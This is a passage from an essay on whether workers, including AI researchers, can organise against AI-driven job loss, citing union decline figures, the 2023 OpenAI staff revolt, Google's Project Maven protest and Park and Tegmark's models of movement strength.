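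The argument goes too far in claiming that lawyers have no community like the steelworkers', because lawyers have professional bodies and licensing laws protect them. The claim fits programmers better. According to The New Republic, the first certified union at a major American technology company formed only in 2022, at the games company Activision Blizzard.

Organised trades can also disappear slowly. Suppose a union has 10,000 members, 4 per cent leave each year and employers hire nobody new. It will have about 6,600 members after 10 years and half its original membership after 17. Dues will fall at the same rate, and the remaining members will be closer to retirement. They may prefer a guarantee for themselves to a campaign for people who never entered the trade. The payroll evidence on young workers suggests that this slow decline is the more immediate danger.

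The New Republic expresses hope that shared hardship will eventually create a new kind of solidarity. It cites research at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that used mathematical models of social networks and found that an idea spread to the majority once 10 per cent of a population was committed to it. In those models, the committed minority never changed its mind, but its opponents could. AI companies and their investors are also committed to their position, and they have far more money.

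### People who build AI systems

AI researchers and engineers do work that could help make many other people replaceable. There are few of them, and employers have competed hard to hire them. Park and Tegmark report that companies offered AI specialists as much as $900,000 a year in 2023. By Olson's reasoning, a group this small should find it easier to act together than millions of office workers would.

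In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. This showed how much power the staff had, but they used it to restore their employer's leadership, and many had a financial stake in the company's success.

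Google's employees have used similar power for a wider purpose. In 2018 several thousand signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. The pledge covered people who had never heard of the campaign, but it was a company policy, which is easier to abandon than a law, and Google dropped it in 2025.

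High pay may discourage such campaigns, as a buyout does. An engineer with valuable shares would lose money if her company slowed down, so she might have to act out of conscience. She could also be fired or sued if she published confidential evidence. Park and Tegmark suggest that outsiders offer whistleblowers legal advice and contacts in government and the media, which would make speaking up less risky.

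They regard persuading insiders as a way of dividing the opponent. In their model, a movement split in two has a 39 per cent chance of winning against an opponent four times as strong and divided into 10 parts. If insiders' dissent split the same opponent into 12 parts, the chance would rise to 56 per cent, almost as high as if the movement had united instead.

Researchers could also lose their leverage. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has since left, wrote that coding agents had changed programming within two months and could now complete large, long tasks, according to The New Republic. If AI systems took over most of the work of developing their successors, a company could carry on even if its researchers refused to work. Each of the few people still needed might then have even more power, but the company could more easily pay them to stay.
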